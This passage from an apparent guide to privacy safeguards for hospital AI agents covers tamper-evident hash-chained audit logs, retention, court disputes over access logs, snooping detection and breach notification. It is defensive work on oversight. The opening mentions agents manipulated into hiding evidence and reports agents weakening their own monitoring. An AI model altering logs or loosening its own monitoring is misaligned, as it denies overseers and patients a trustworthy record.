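The memory software should write each log entry before it releases any item to the model. The agent doesn't need permission to edit, delete or pause the log, so the software that runs it should have no password for the log's storage. Then, if a caller persuades the agent to misbehave, the agent can't hide the evidence by changing the log. Agents can also interfere with monitoring without anyone persuading them to. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring.

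People can tamper with logs too. In a federal survey described by the law firm Corboy & Demetrio (2014), nearly half of the hospitals said their systems gave people inappropriate ways to delete, disable or alter the log. Certified systems must now log any such change of status, but that entry is useful only if the person who made the change can't delete it. The staff who run the agent should therefore not also administer the log.

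Writing the log entry first means that a fault in the log stops the agent from recalling anything. That is acceptable for a call about an appointment but not for an emergency override, so the software should save override entries on the local machine and copy them to the main log when the connection returns.

### Making changes visible with a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string with a strong hash function, such as those in the SHA-2 family. The federal certification standards set SHA-2 as their minimum.

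A hash chain uses this to tie log entries together. Let H be the hash function and h₀ a fixed starting value. For each new entry, the software calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

and stores hₙ with the entry. Each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it, and therefore on every earlier entry. Suppose someone removes M-208 from the clerk's entry, number 212. The entry no longer matches h₂₁₂. If the person recalculates h₂₁₂, then h₂₁₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain.

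A person who controls the whole log can recalculate the entire chain in seconds, so the chain needs a witness. Every hour, the software sends the latest hash to an organisation that neither the hospital nor its supplier controls. This witness stores the hash with the time. A reviewer later recalculates the chain and compares the result with the witness's copy.

| What went wrong | Whether the chain and the witness's copy reveal it |
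|---|---|
| Someone edited or deleted an entry from last week | Yes |
| Someone did so and recalculated every later hash | Yes, though the chain alone would not |
| Someone cut off the last ten minutes of entries | Not if the witness has no hash from those minutes |
| The software never wrote an entry | No |
| An entry was false when the software wrote it | No |

If the clerk borrowed a colleague's login, the chain will preserve the colleague's name instead of the clerk's. The chain also can't restore an altered entry's original text. That requires an older copy of the log.

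Missing entries need a different check. The memory database can keep its own count of the items it releases, and software can compare that count with the log each night. Somebody should find the cause of any difference, though it may only be a fault. An administrator who controls both systems could still falsify both the count and the log, and Zhu and colleagues concede that their specification does not protect against this.

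It is better to give each patient a separate chain, because with one chain for the whole hospital, nobody could verify a patient's entries without everyone else's. Each hour, the software puts the latest hash from every chain into one list and sends the witness a hash of the list. The patient's lawyer can then check her chain using her own entries and the list, which contains no readable information about other patients.

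### A second copy of the confidences

The main objection to a thorough log is that it duplicates the information it is supposed to protect. If it contains the clerk's question, the text of each item and the agent's reply, a thief can get this information from the log without accessing the memory. The log probably also lasts longer, so it would preserve Joan's remark about drinking for years after the agent had deleted it.

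Logging less has a cost as well. If a patient complains that the agent told her sister about a miscarriage, a log that shows only "memory search" is no help. The operator has three main designs to choose from:

| Design | What a reviewer can see | What a thief gets from the log | What happens when Joan deletes an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content logging: the log holds the full text | Everything, for as long as the log lasts | A second copy of the confidences | The text survives in the log |
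| References with hashes: the log holds item numbers and a hash of each text | Who received which item and when, and whether a surviving copy is genuine | Names, times, destinations and item numbers | The number remains but leads to nothing |
| Split storage: references in the log, full text in a separate sealed store for a short time | The same, plus the exact words while the sealed copy lasts | The same as for references, unless the thief also gets the sealed store and its keys | The operator also destroys the key to the sealed copy |

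References have some precedent in hospital logs. *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2025) describes the version of the ASTM standard that applied in 2014, which required a log to include a "pointer" to information that someone had changed or deleted. Federal guidance allowed a hospital to meet this requirement by keeping the old version of the document. That works for medical records, but items in an agent's memory are supposed to expire. After Joan's item expires, the reference alone can't show what the item contained.

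Ordinary hashes would also protect Joan less than they appear to, because memory items are short and predictable. A thief could hash "reported drinking again" and a few thousand similar phrases, then look for a match. The software should use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key stored elsewhere, so that a thief without the key can't test guesses.

Split storage is the best choice for a hospital's agent. The sealed store holds the request, the exact text the model received and whatever the agent sent, and encrypts each conversation with its own key. The operator destroys the key after 30 days, or keeps it longer if there is a complaint or legal claim. Opening the store requires two people, one from the privacy office, and leaves an entry in the log. If Joan asks for a deletion while she has a complaint open, staff should warn her that it could destroy her evidence.

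This design has more parts to maintain, and it doesn't work well for people who complain late. A patient who learns after four months that her employer knows about her illness will find the reference but not the text it points to. Keeping the sealed text for a year would help her, but it would also keep a year of every other patient's conversations in storage. Thirty days seems the better default because most conversations never lead to a complaint. The hospital could reasonably keep letters to employers and insurers for longer, since there are few of them and the recipients already have copies.

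The log's references to memory items are sensitive even without the items' text. An entry showing that an addiction nurse asked for one of Joan's items reveals a good deal about her. Item numbers should be random, and rule codes should not contain words such as "alcohol". The hospital should treat the log as PHI, limit who can search it, and log those searches too.

Engineers also need records of crashes and slow replies. Zhu and colleagues keep these operational logs separate from the audit log and redact sensitive fields from both, so an engineer fixing a fault has no reason to open the access log. Neo4j warns that metadata, logs and embeddings (the lists of numbers that a search index uses) may expose information even when the message is encrypted. Encrypting a message does little to protect it if a debugging tool can copy the text.

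### How long to keep the log

HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, including written security policies and records of any activity that the Security Rule requires them to document. The rule doesn't specify how long to keep access logs. Six years is a cautious starting point, but state law, contracts and time limits for malpractice claims may require a longer period.

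The Rush case shows how long a dispute can last. The family sued in 2018 over a birth in March 2014, asked for the logs in January 2019, and was still arguing about them in May 2025, more than eleven years after the birth. A hospital whose agent talks to pregnant women or children should ask its lawyers about a longer retention period.

Storage space is not a serious constraint. If an agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, with 20 entries each and 1 kilobyte per entry, six years of log entries take up about 88 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. However, a longer log exposes more data if someone steals it.

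When the retention period ends, the software should delete the entries and keep the last hash before the cut as the new starting value, so that the remaining entries can still be verified. Operators should check that their software really deletes data. In Neo4j's library, for example, archiving an old conversation only marks it as archived, so its messages stay in the database and the agent can still retrieve them unless the developer prevents it.

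The choice of fields is harder to correct later. Rush's director of clinical information systems testified that newer Epic software could log word-for-word changes but could not reconstruct them for records created in an older version. Similarly, an operator that waits until its third year to add a "present" field, which records who was listening, will have no record of this for the first two years.

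### What patients can see

Norwegian patients can see who has read their records, but US patients have weaker rights. HIPAA lets them ask for an account of certain disclosures outside the organisation, but it exempts disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, which cover most of what happens to a record.

In 2011 HHS proposed giving patients an access report. As Duffy describes it, the report would have listed the date, time and name for each access and, where available, the information opened and the action taken. It would have omitted the reason for each access, because HHS thought the work of identifying it outweighed the benefit to patients. This was only a proposal, so American patients should not expect a hospital to provide such a report on request.

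A raw log would not satisfy many of them anyway. At Northwestern Memorial, staff from the records department (health information management) had opened records from 93.7% of hospital visits. Patients would find strangers on almost every list, under job titles such as "OR RN SC- Primary".

An agent's log contains more of the explanation for each access, so an operator can tell patients more. Joan's list could include a line such as "10 November, 4:10 p.m. An appointments clerk asked why you missed an appointment. The agent did not share anything you had told it." The line should also name the clerk, because Joan knows that the clerk is her neighbour and the privacy office does not. Some staff will worry about angry patients, so the hospital should be able to withhold a name where there is a specific risk.

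The list needs limits on who can see it and what it shows. If Joan's daughter has proxy access to the portal, the list should be hidden from her unless Joan shares it. The daughter also has some claim to privacy. If she phones to ask whether her mother is drinking, a complete list would show Joan the question. For questions from relatives, the list could show only whether the agent disclosed something.

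### Access logs in court

Patients who sue have a stronger claim to the log. In the best-known case, Prieto v. Rush University Medical Center, Angela Prieto sued on her son's behalf, alleging that negligence caused him brain damage at birth. Rush produced logs it called "audit trails", which showed the time, user, workstation and part of the record for each access, but not whether anyone had changed the record. During a court-ordered inspection, staff opened a second tool that distinguished viewing, printing, exporting and modifying, but it didn't show what the changes were.

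In January 2022 the trial court concluded that Rush was still withholding revision data, among other misconduct, and entered judgment against the hospital on liability. *Sanctions against health system demonstrate that it's time to get serious* (2022), an article in a risk management journal, called this a "nightmare scenario" for a health system.

In May 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court told the trial court to vacate that judgment and instead find Rush in "friendly contempt", so that the hospital could appeal. The trial court did so and imposed a $50 penalty. Two years later the Appellate Court of Illinois vacated the contempt finding as well. It found that the medical record Rush produced in 2019 already contained every version of each changed entry, with its author and time, and that nobody had shown the system could produce the word-by-word list Prieto wanted. The trial judge had seen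 such lists in other cases and assumed the system could produce one.

The court did find that Rush had wrongly failed to produce records from a second system, and it expressed no view on the other misconduct findings. Its order is generally not a precedent. Still, much of the four-year dispute arose because people used the same words for different logs. A hospital that runs an agent should keep a short description of what each log contains and what it can't produce, with the date of every change.

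The Appellate Court of Illinois' later decision in *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025) is more useful to patients, and it is a published opinion. A woman alleged that surgeons at Loyola University Medical Center had operated on the wrong part of her spine. Loyola produced a log that ended on the day she moved to another hospital. Her consultant said that it lacked at least four standard fields and that the hospital had apparently filtered the entries. The court upheld an order letting him oversee a new, unfiltered extraction, which he expected to take no more than three hours. It accepted that later entries mattered, because someone could have changed the record at any time until the hospital handed it over.

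The court based its ruling on Illinois's rules for exchanging evidence in lawsuits and did not decide whether HIPAA's right to see one's record includes the log, so a patient who hasn't sued can't rely on it. The New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff's Medical Records* describes a malpractice case in which a New York appeals court also allowed a patient to obtain the log.

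A hospital should expect the same request for an agent's log. It should be able to export all of one patient's entries, with every field, in a file that the patient's expert can search. Numbered entries would show whether any were missing, and the witness's hashes would show whether anyone had changed them since. Loyola had neither when Burnette's consultant questioned its five spreadsheets, so it could offer only its lawyers' assurance that the log was complete.

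## Detecting improper access in the logs

HIPAA requires hospitals to review their access logs regularly, but some never do. In its 2024 investigations, the HHS Office for Civil Rights found that some organisations reviewed no records of activity, some did so only after a breach or another security incident, and some did so at irregular intervals. The office gives no count, and it mostly investigates organisations that have already reported a breach, so these failures may be less common elsewhere. Twelve breach investigations ended in a settlement or penalty that year, and four of them, including the one concerning Gulf Coast Pain Management's former contractor, cited a failure to review activity regularly.

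Access logs are too large for people to read in full. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that a record system at the University of Michigan logged more than 4 million accesses in one week. A full-time reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need about three and a half years. Software therefore has to select which accesses a person reviews, and researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

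### Fixed rules

The simplest method uses rules to flag any access that fits a suspicious pattern, such as an employee opening the record of a famous patient, a co-worker in the same department, or someone with the same surname or address. These rules need no training data, and a privacy officer can explain them to an employee in one sentence. They also target the snooping on relatives and co-workers that hospitals report to HHS.

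Most of the accesses that auditing rules flag are proper. Just under 1% of Americans are called Smith, so a nurse called Smith who opens 50 records a day would set off a rule that flags matching surnames every two or three days. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system and found that five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the high-risk accesses. That range is a minimum for false positives, because many of the remaining accesses presumably had other proper reasons.

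In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied more than 10 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which produced over 26,000 alerts. They write that most alerts in practice are false positives and that hospitals get far more than they can investigate. At Vanderbilt's rate, a hospital with a million accesses a day would get about 2,600 alerts a day.

Rules also fail to flag anyone who doesn't match their criteria, such as a former partner who doesn't share the patient's surname or address.

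### Learning from privacy officers' decisions

A supervised model learns from examples that people have labelled. In the best-known project, which began publishing in 2011, security officers at two Boston hospitals marked accesses in logs from 2009 as proper or improper. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes the full dataset of 34.1 million accesses over six months. The officers labelled 1,504 of these, and about one in eight of the labelled accesses was a violation.

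The software described each access by 37 features, such as whether the employee was a doctor, whether the patient had visited within the past week, and whether the two shared a surname. The 2011 model scored each access by adding up the weighted features. Near the end of that study, the hospitals investigated employees the model had flagged. They warned and retrained several, and one faced dismissal. The model therefore found real snooping, but nobody can tell how much it missed.

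Researchers usually grade these models by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of improper accesses caught against the share of proper ones wrongly flagged. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen improper access a higher score than a randomly chosen proper one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

A follow-up from the same project, *Anomaly and signature filtering improve classifier performance for detection of suspicious access to EHRs* (Kim, Grillo and colleagues, 2011), added two filters before the model, one that applied fixed rules and one that detected unusual accesses. The AUC was 0.998 with 25.5 million accesses filtered this way and 0.960 in a control arm of 8.6 million unfiltered accesses. The two arms contained different accesses, so part of the gain may reflect easier examples.

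Menon and colleagues borrowed a technique from film recommendations, collaborative filtering, which predicts how a person will rate a film from past ratings. Here the software predicts how suspicious it is for employee u to open the record of patient p:

score = f(w·x + aᵤ·bₚ + cᵤ + dₚ + m)

The term w·x is the weighted sum of features, as in the older model. cᵤ is higher for employees with past violations, and dₚ is higher for patients whose records were involved in past violations. The product aᵤ·bₚ accounts for combinations of employee and patient, such as an employee who violates the rules only with one kind of patient. The constant m sets the baseline, and f converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

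This raised the AUC from 0.969 to 0.992. The model also found some patterns that a privacy officer could act on. Records of patients who had died more than a year earlier were especially likely to be accessed improperly, most of all by a group of employees who each opened more than 200 records a day. The security officers valued such insights more than the extra accuracy.

An AUC this close to 1 sounds like a solved problem. But subtracting it from 1 gives the average share of proper accesses that score higher than an improper one, and a hospital has a great many proper accesses:

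| Model | AUC | Proper accesses, per million, that outscore an improper one on average |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm, no filters | 0.960 | 40,000 |
| Weighted features | 0.969 | 31,000 |
| Collaborative filtering with features | 0.992 | 8,000 |
| Combined filters | 0.998 | 2,000 |

The models were tested on different sets of accesses, so the table doesn't show which is best. Even with the model in the last row, a reviewer reading from the highest score down would typically read about 2,000 proper accesses before reaching a given improper one.

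### Comparing staff with their colleagues

Other methods need no labels. They link employees who open the same patients' records, which produces clusters that roughly match wards and teams, and then look for people whose accesses don't fit their cluster. Duffy lists several such systems from around 2011 to 2013 and incorporated one of them, CADS, into a review screen that colours log entries by alert level.

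These systems have had weaker tests. *Specializing network analysis to detect anomalous insider actions* measured detection on simulated intrusions, in which one employee made between 1 and 100 invented accesses. Invented accesses may be easier to spot than those of a curious employee, who tends to look up people she knows. Those people often live nearby and use the same clinic, so her colleagues open their records too. Menon and colleagues point out that the studies of colleague networks used no labelled accesses from a real hospital, so they could not report how well they detected real violations.

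### Clearing accesses that have a reason

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a reason for each access rather than looking for suspicious ones. A person then checks the accesses for which it finds no reason. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave on January 3, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened her record that day.

The software treats an explanation for an access as a path through the hospital's databases from the patient to the employee. If Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave, the path goes from Alice to the appointment to Dr. Dave. An appointment with another doctor does not by itself explain Dr. Dave's access, but it could if both doctors work in the same department, because the path can then go through the department to him.

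A general pattern of this kind is called an explanation template, and one template can clear thousands of accesses. The software finds templates by searching for paths that explain many log entries, and an administrator approves them. The software also has to infer information missing from the database. For example, the Michigan database did not record which nurses worked with which doctors, so the software inferred teams from the records they opened.

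The templates explained over 94% of the more than 4.5 million accesses in a week's log, giving patients and reviewers a readable reason for each explained access. As many as 270,000 accesses could still be unexplained.

An explanation shows that there was a proper reason to open the record, but the employee may have had a different one. One of the example templates clears an access if the same person has opened the record before, so a snooper would have to get past the check only once. The department template has a similar weakness, because it clears everyone who works alongside the doctor, including anyone who knows the patient personally.

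### Why accuracy figures flatter

Labels are scarce because each one takes a lot of work. To decide whether one access was proper, the Boston officers made phone calls, sent emails, interviewed the employee's supervisor and checked several other systems. They labelled less than 0.01% of the log.

Officers also chose which accesses to label, and they tended to pick conspicuous cases. They found it natural to identify a suspicious employee and then sample that person's accesses. As a result, every employee in the data had either only violations or none. A model given the employees' identities could have scored almost perfectly by memorising them, so Menon and colleagues had to remove the identities and keep only groups of similar staff. A high score on such data shows that a model can find the kind of snooper officers already notice.

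The proportion of improper accesses in the data also affects how many of a detector's alerts are correct. If a detector catches 90% of improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones, 93% of its alerts would be correct on the Boston labels, where one access in eight was a violation. If only one access in 10,000 were improper, less than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. In *Securing electronic health records against insider-threats*, Hurst, Tekinerdogan and colleagues (2022) report 98.96% accuracy for their best method on data from a UK hospital. Apparently 107 of the 5,754 test items were anomalies, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 98.1%.

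Their results table also seems to have its labels swapped. As printed, it shows 107 alerts, of which 48 were real. But the total is 107 for all three methods they tested, which makes sense only if it is the number of true anomalies. In that case the best method missed 59 of them. Other outlier-detection software had originally labelled the anomalies in the data, with some human confirmation, so even a correct alert would mean only that something was unusual, not that anyone had snooped.

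Other researchers avoid the shortage of labels by simulating the logs. Yeng and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and then tested common methods this way. In their anomaly tests, the best precision (the share of alerts that are real) was 0.655, so about a third of the alerts were false even in a simulation.

Newer methods have not fixed this. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* uses a neural network trained to compress and rebuild normal activity, and flags whatever the network rebuilds badly. The paper notes that tests on real audit logs are rare. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of methods for data shared between providers, finds that early research relied on logs with little context, mostly studied one provider at a time and lacked validated measures. A hospital buying detection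 software in 2026 should therefore ask the supplier how many alerts a day it produced at a similar hospital, and how many were real.

### A million reads a day

Suppose a hospital's staff open records a million times a day and 100 of those reads are improper. Nobody knows the real number, but most employees don't snoop, so a small one is plausible. If a detector catches 90% of the improper reads and wrongly flags a share f of the proper ones, then

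share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + f × 999,900)

The hours in this table assume ten minutes per alert, as in the estimate for override reviews:

| False positive rate, f | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 1,682 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 182 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% | 32 |

At 1%, a single day's alerts would take one full-time reviewer more than a year. At 0.01%, the results are good enough to act on, but the hospital would still have 190 alerts a day, or about 5,700 a month. *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018), from Johns Hopkins Medicine, reports that the organization's privacy office investigated about 20 to 40 cases a month using commercial detection software and had found 237 violations by then.

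The result also depends on how common snooping is. With ten improper reads a day instead of 100, only 8% of alerts would be real at the lowest rate in the table.

Combining the two methods reduces false alerts but can miss more improper reads. If explanation templates first clear 94% of the proper reads, a detector with a 1% false positive rate has about 60,000 left to judge and raises about 600 false alerts. If the templates clear none of the improper reads, 13% of alerts are real, up from 0.9% without the templates. But if half of the improper reads have an innocent-looking explanation, the templates clear those too, and the hospital catches 45 a day instead of 90, without knowing it missed the others.

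Most privacy offices should set the alert threshold according to how many alerts they can investigate properly. They should also review a few randomly chosen cases from below the threshold, so that staff cannot learn exactly which accesses will escape review. A random sample won't show how much the detector misses, though, because improper reads can be too rare to appear in it. If one read in 10,000 is improper, a sample of 1,000 reads will contain none about 90% of the time.

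### Warning people that someone may check

A hospital can get more from limited reviewing time by warning some users before they open a record. Yan and colleagues model this as a game between an auditor and a snooper. When an access sets off an alert, the software may immediately display a warning such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" Reviewers later check some of the alerts.

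Let g be what the snooper gains if nobody checks, and l what she loses if somebody does. If the chance of a check after a warning is a, she expects to gain

(1 − a)g − a·l

and she does better to stop once a reaches g ÷ (g + l). If being caught costs nine times what the snooping is worth to her, a 10% chance is enough.

Suppose a hospital has 100 alerts and time to check five, and that a 10% chance of being caught deters snoopers but a 5% chance does not. If reviewers spread their checks evenly, each snooper faces a 5% chance and all of them go ahead. If the software instead warns a random half of users and reviewers make all five checks within that half, the warned snoopers face a 10% chance and stop, which prevents half of the snooping with the same staff.

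On the Vanderbilt data, a more elaborate version of this strategy consistently gave the auditor a better expected result than methods without warnings. This result depends on assumed gains and losses, not on observations of staff. Real snoopers may not weigh their chances as carefully as the model assumes. A warning may also deter a doctor who needs the record, though the model accounts for this.

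A health agent could show the same kind of warning, but the type of question should trigger it, so that the warning doesn't reveal whether a private item exists.

### Why an agent's account has no useful normal

Most of these methods compare an account with its own past or with similar accounts. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes detection software that learns the usual pattern of requests to a record system and raises an alert when an account makes many requests in a short time or makes requests outside its normal scope. The software also has a module that spots bots by their request rate.

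A health agent is a bot that makes many requests in a short time every working day, reads at any hour, and deals with patients from every department. If the hospital raises the threshold to stop the constant alerts this activity causes, an intruder who gets the agent's login can read just as fast without setting one off. And if the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, one clerk's improper question makes no visible difference to the account's total.

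The log described in the previous section records the person behind each request, so the software can build a baseline for that person instead. This works well for staff who use the agent daily but poorly for patients, who averaged about one call each in the study by Sanz Ausin and colleagues. However, a patient's proper use is easy to define because it concerns only that patient.

When an operator updates the model or the memory software, the agent may retrieve different items for the same question, which can change every user's access pattern at once. The monitoring software should therefore compare activity only within the same version, and the privacy office should expect more false alerts for a week or two after an update.

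Improper access is also easier to detect in an agent's log because the log contains the question, so software can compare what someone asked for with what the agent read. In a record system, software has to infer the reason for an access from appointments and staff lists. Agents' logs are smaller too. At 20 entries per conversation, 2,000 conversations a day produce 40,000 entries. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise 40 false alerts a day, which would take just under seven hours to review.

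### Signals tied to the request

The five signals below are proposals for health agents. Researchers have tested counterparts to some of them in record systems, but a hospital should test all five on its own agent before relying on them.

| Signal | A harmless cause | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads items unrelated to the question | The search picked a poor match | Explanation templates, tested on a real hospital log, make a similar comparison |
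| One session covers several patients | A ward handover | Tested in part: the Boston models used the number of records an employee opened |
| One person's requests are refused repeatedly | A private item matches every routine question | A proposal, without a test in the studies above |
| Information goes to an unusual destination | The patient has changed insurer | A proposal, without a test in the studies above |
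| Someone reads a decoy record | An engineer's test, or a backup | Security teams use decoys in other systems; a proposal for agent memory |

The software flags reads of items unrelated to the question. It gives each question and each item a topic, such as scheduling or medicines, and checks whether the topics match. This catches faulty searches as well as callers who have manipulated the agent. It fails if the agent loads all of a patient's memories on every call, as the phone agent described earlier does, because nearly every read would then look unrelated. The operator of such an agent has to compare the question with what the agent said or sent instead.

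A session opened by a patient should involve only that patient, or two patients if she is someone's proxy. A session that involves more should be reviewed immediately, and the software can reasonably stop it. Staff sessions should be compared with the day's work. A clerk who asks about 30 patients on tomorrow's appointment list is doing her job, but she may have no work reason to ask about three patients from different clinics.

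A single refused read means little, because staff who ask ordinary questions often touch on something private without knowing it. Repeated refusals to one person are more informative, but the software has to account for which patient the questions are about. If every clerk who asks why Joan missed an appointment gets a refusal, the cause is the private item about Joan. If one clerk gets five refusals about Joan while her colleagues never ask, the cause is probably the clerk. Menon and colleagues separated these two causes in the same way, with the terms cᵤ and dₚ.

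One sign of improper access is a message sent to a destination that is on the operator's permitted list but makes no sense for the patient, such as an insurer with whom she has no open claim. Checking destinations against claims and signed authorisations would probably work better than checking them against past messages, because many proper letters are the first of their kind.

A decoy is a fictitious patient about whom the operator gives the agent a few private memories. Nobody has a reason to read these memories, so almost any read is worth investigating, which makes decoys the best answer to the base-rate problem. They are well suited to detecting attackers who try to extract everything in memory and software faults that mix up patients. They can't detect someone who is curious about one real person and reads only that person's memories.

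Hospitals need to use decoys carefully. The invented patient should exist only in the agent's memory, because otherwise clinicians may try to phone her and analysts may include her in their statistics. The operator should never plant a false item among the agent's memories of a real patient, because an emergency doctor might believe it.

A hospital can measure how well these signals work by having a staff member, with the privacy office's permission, ask the agent improper questions about invented patients. The office then counts how many lead to an alert. If 18 of 20 do, the estimated detection rate is 90%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The tests should include polite, plausible questions, because real snoopers are unlikely to ask for "all private items".

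### The clerk again

Joan's neighbour, the appointments clerk, is a hard case for nearly every method. Suppose she opens Joan's medical record once, out of curiosity:

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Surname rule | No alert, because the names differ |
| Address rule | An alert, if the hospital compares staff and patient addresses |
| High-volume check | No alert, because she opened one record |
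| Supervised model | Uncertain, since it learned mainly from conspicuous cases |
| Comparison with colleagues | Probably no alert, because other clerks at the clinic open Joan's record |
| Explanation templates | Probably cleared, because Joan had an appointment at the clinic |

Only the address rule is likely to work, but it will also flag every other employee who lives near a patient, which in a small town could be most of the staff.

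Asking the agent leaves better evidence. The log entry for her question about the missed appointment, including the refused item, shouldn't lead to an investigation by itself, but it is useful when combined with other signals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one question in 10,000 is improper. An address match is 20 times as common among improper questions as among proper ones, and a refused read is 30 times as common. If the two signals are independent, the odds that a question with both is improper rise from 1 to 9,999 to 600 to 9,999, a probability of about 6%. If there are also repeated refusals about the same patient, and these are another ten times as common among improper questions, the probability rises to about 38%, which still leaves the clerk more likely innocent than not. Real signals overlap, so the true figures would be lower.

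The software should therefore queue her for review by a person instead of suspending her login. The reviewer can start without speaking to her and check whether Joan missed an appointment that day, whether the clerk rebooked it, and whether the clerk asked the same question about other patients who didn't turn up. She was probably doing her job if she asked about all of them, but if she asked only about Joan, on three different days, and never rebooked anything, the privacy office has good reason to open a case.

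## Investigating a suspected leak and notifying people

Once the privacy office opens a case about the clerk, it has to find out what she learned about Joan and whether the hospital must tell Joan. It has to answer the same questions when the agent leaks information by mistake. Suppose that, after an update to the memory software, the agent phones Peter, another patient with diabetes, and says, "Last time, Joan, you told me you were drinking again." Peter mentions this to a nurse the next day.

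The nurse may not recognise this as a privacy incident. RadarFirst's *When AI Connects to Health Records, Privacy Governance Must Become Incident-Ready* gives similar examples, such as a generated summary sent to the wrong recipient or a model that infers a condition the user never mentioned. RadarFirst sells incident-management software, but its advice to handle these events through the same process as other privacy incidents is sound. If the nurse reports a wrong name to the IT helpdesk and the helpdesk closes the ticket as a glitch, the legal deadline for telling Joan keeps running.

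### From alert to closure

The following procedure is a proposal that a hospital should rehearse before it needs it:

1. Record the time of the alert and put one person in charge.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the log entries and the witness's latest hash, save the current version of each memory item involved, and pause the 30-day destruction of the sealed conversation texts. If the leak is still happening, stop it first.
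3. Suspend the login, tool or function that caused the leak.
4. Reconstruct what the agent retrieved, what it said or sent, and who received it.
5. Trace the copies, including those in other agents' memory.
6. Remove or correct them, and tell any clinician who may have relied on them.
7. Decide whether the law treats the incident as a breach, and write down why.
8. Notify the people affected and the authorities.
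9. Change the rule that failed, and repeat the original mistake as a test. Close the case only when the test passes.

The suspension should be as narrow as the evidence allows. The clerk keeps her login while the office investigates. But in Peter's case, the update may have mixed up any number of patients, so the hospital should switch off recall for everyone whose calls use the new version. The agent can still phone them, but it has to ask about medicines and allergies as if for the first time. Emergency doctors should keep their override, with a warning on the screen that an item may belong to someone else.

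To reconstruct what happened, the investigator needs separate lists of what the agent retrieved and what it disclosed. The log entry for Peter's call shows that the agent retrieved Joan's item, M-208, for a different patient. The investigator can find other calls with the same fault by searching for every entry since the update where the item's owner and the patient don't match. In some of those calls, the agent will have loaded another patient's item but never mentioned it, which the investigator can check in the sealed texts.

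The investigator can also replay a call in a test system, using invented patients and the same software versions. One replay is not enough. If the agent mentions the wrong item in 5% of runs, the investigator needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

### Following the copies

A clerk who reads a note makes no new copies of it unless she writes it down. When an agent says something on a call, its own software may save the remark again. Joan's drinking could spread from Peter's call like this:

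| Where the copy goes | What is wrong with it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of Peter's call | It contains Joan's information | Seal a copy as evidence, then delete the passage |
| New memory item under Peter's number | It describes Peter as drinking again | Delete it and its old versions |
| Peter's summary and search index | Both repeat the false item | Rewrite the summary from sound sources and remove the passage from the index |
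| Flag to Peter's nurse | The nurse may advise Peter about alcohol | Phone the nurse |
| Peter's medical record | Other clinicians may believe it | Have a clinician correct the entry, following the hospital's rules for amendments |
| An insurer's agent | It may have saved the fact, or a conclusion drawn from it | Ask the insurer to delete both and confirm in writing |

Joan's original item stays where it is, because the problem was who received it. The investigator follows provenance links from each copy to the next until there are no more copies. The links usually stop at the hospital's boundary. The hospital can ask an insurer to search its own agent's memory, but it can't check the answer. The request should identify the message by number and date, because a request to "delete the reference to Joan's drinking" would disclose her drinking again to whoever opens it.

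The false item about Peter could do more harm than the disclosure, for instance if it leads a doctor to withhold a medicine. A privacy office that looked only for people who had learned Joan's secret would miss this harm.

### HIPAA's test for a breach

HIPAA presumes that any use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit is a breach. According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, an organisation can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that the incident compromised the information. Its risk assessment has to consider at least four factors:

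- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patient;
- who used or received it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Before 2013, organisations had to notify people only if the incident posed a significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Verrill, the presumption effectively reverses that rule, and organisations must assess the risk even when the information never left the building. Ogletree's *No harm no foul no more* explains that HHS had concluded organisations were setting the threshold for notification too high. The organisation bears the burden of proof and must keep either its risk assessment or evidence that an exception applied.

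In the log entry shown earlier, the clerk received no PHI, so her question was not a breach, whatever her motive. The hospital may still discipline her for trying. Now suppose that the agent had answered her, and that she had asked out of curiosity:

| Factor | The agent told the clerk | The agent told Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Drinking, with Joan's full name | Drinking, with a first name |
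| Recipient | An employee with a duty of confidentiality, who is also Joan's neighbour | A patient with no such duty |
| Acquired or viewed | Yes, she read the reply | Yes, he repeated it to a nurse |
| Risk reduced | She promises to tell nobody | He promises to tell nobody |

Hinshaw's *New HIPAA/HITECH Breach Notification Rules for Covered Entities and Business Associates* explains that an employee's assurance may be stronger evidence than an outsider's. But the clerk would be giving hers after breaking the rules, and she lives next door to Joan. The hospital could not honestly call the probability of compromise low, so it would have to tell Joan.

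Peter's case is harder to decide, because he heard only a first name. If he doesn't know a Joan at the clinic, the hospital might be able to show a low probability of compromise. But it would have to be sure he doesn't know her, and patients at the same diabetes clinic often meet. HHS allows an organisation to notify people without doing the assessment, and that is the better choice here.

### Exceptions written for people

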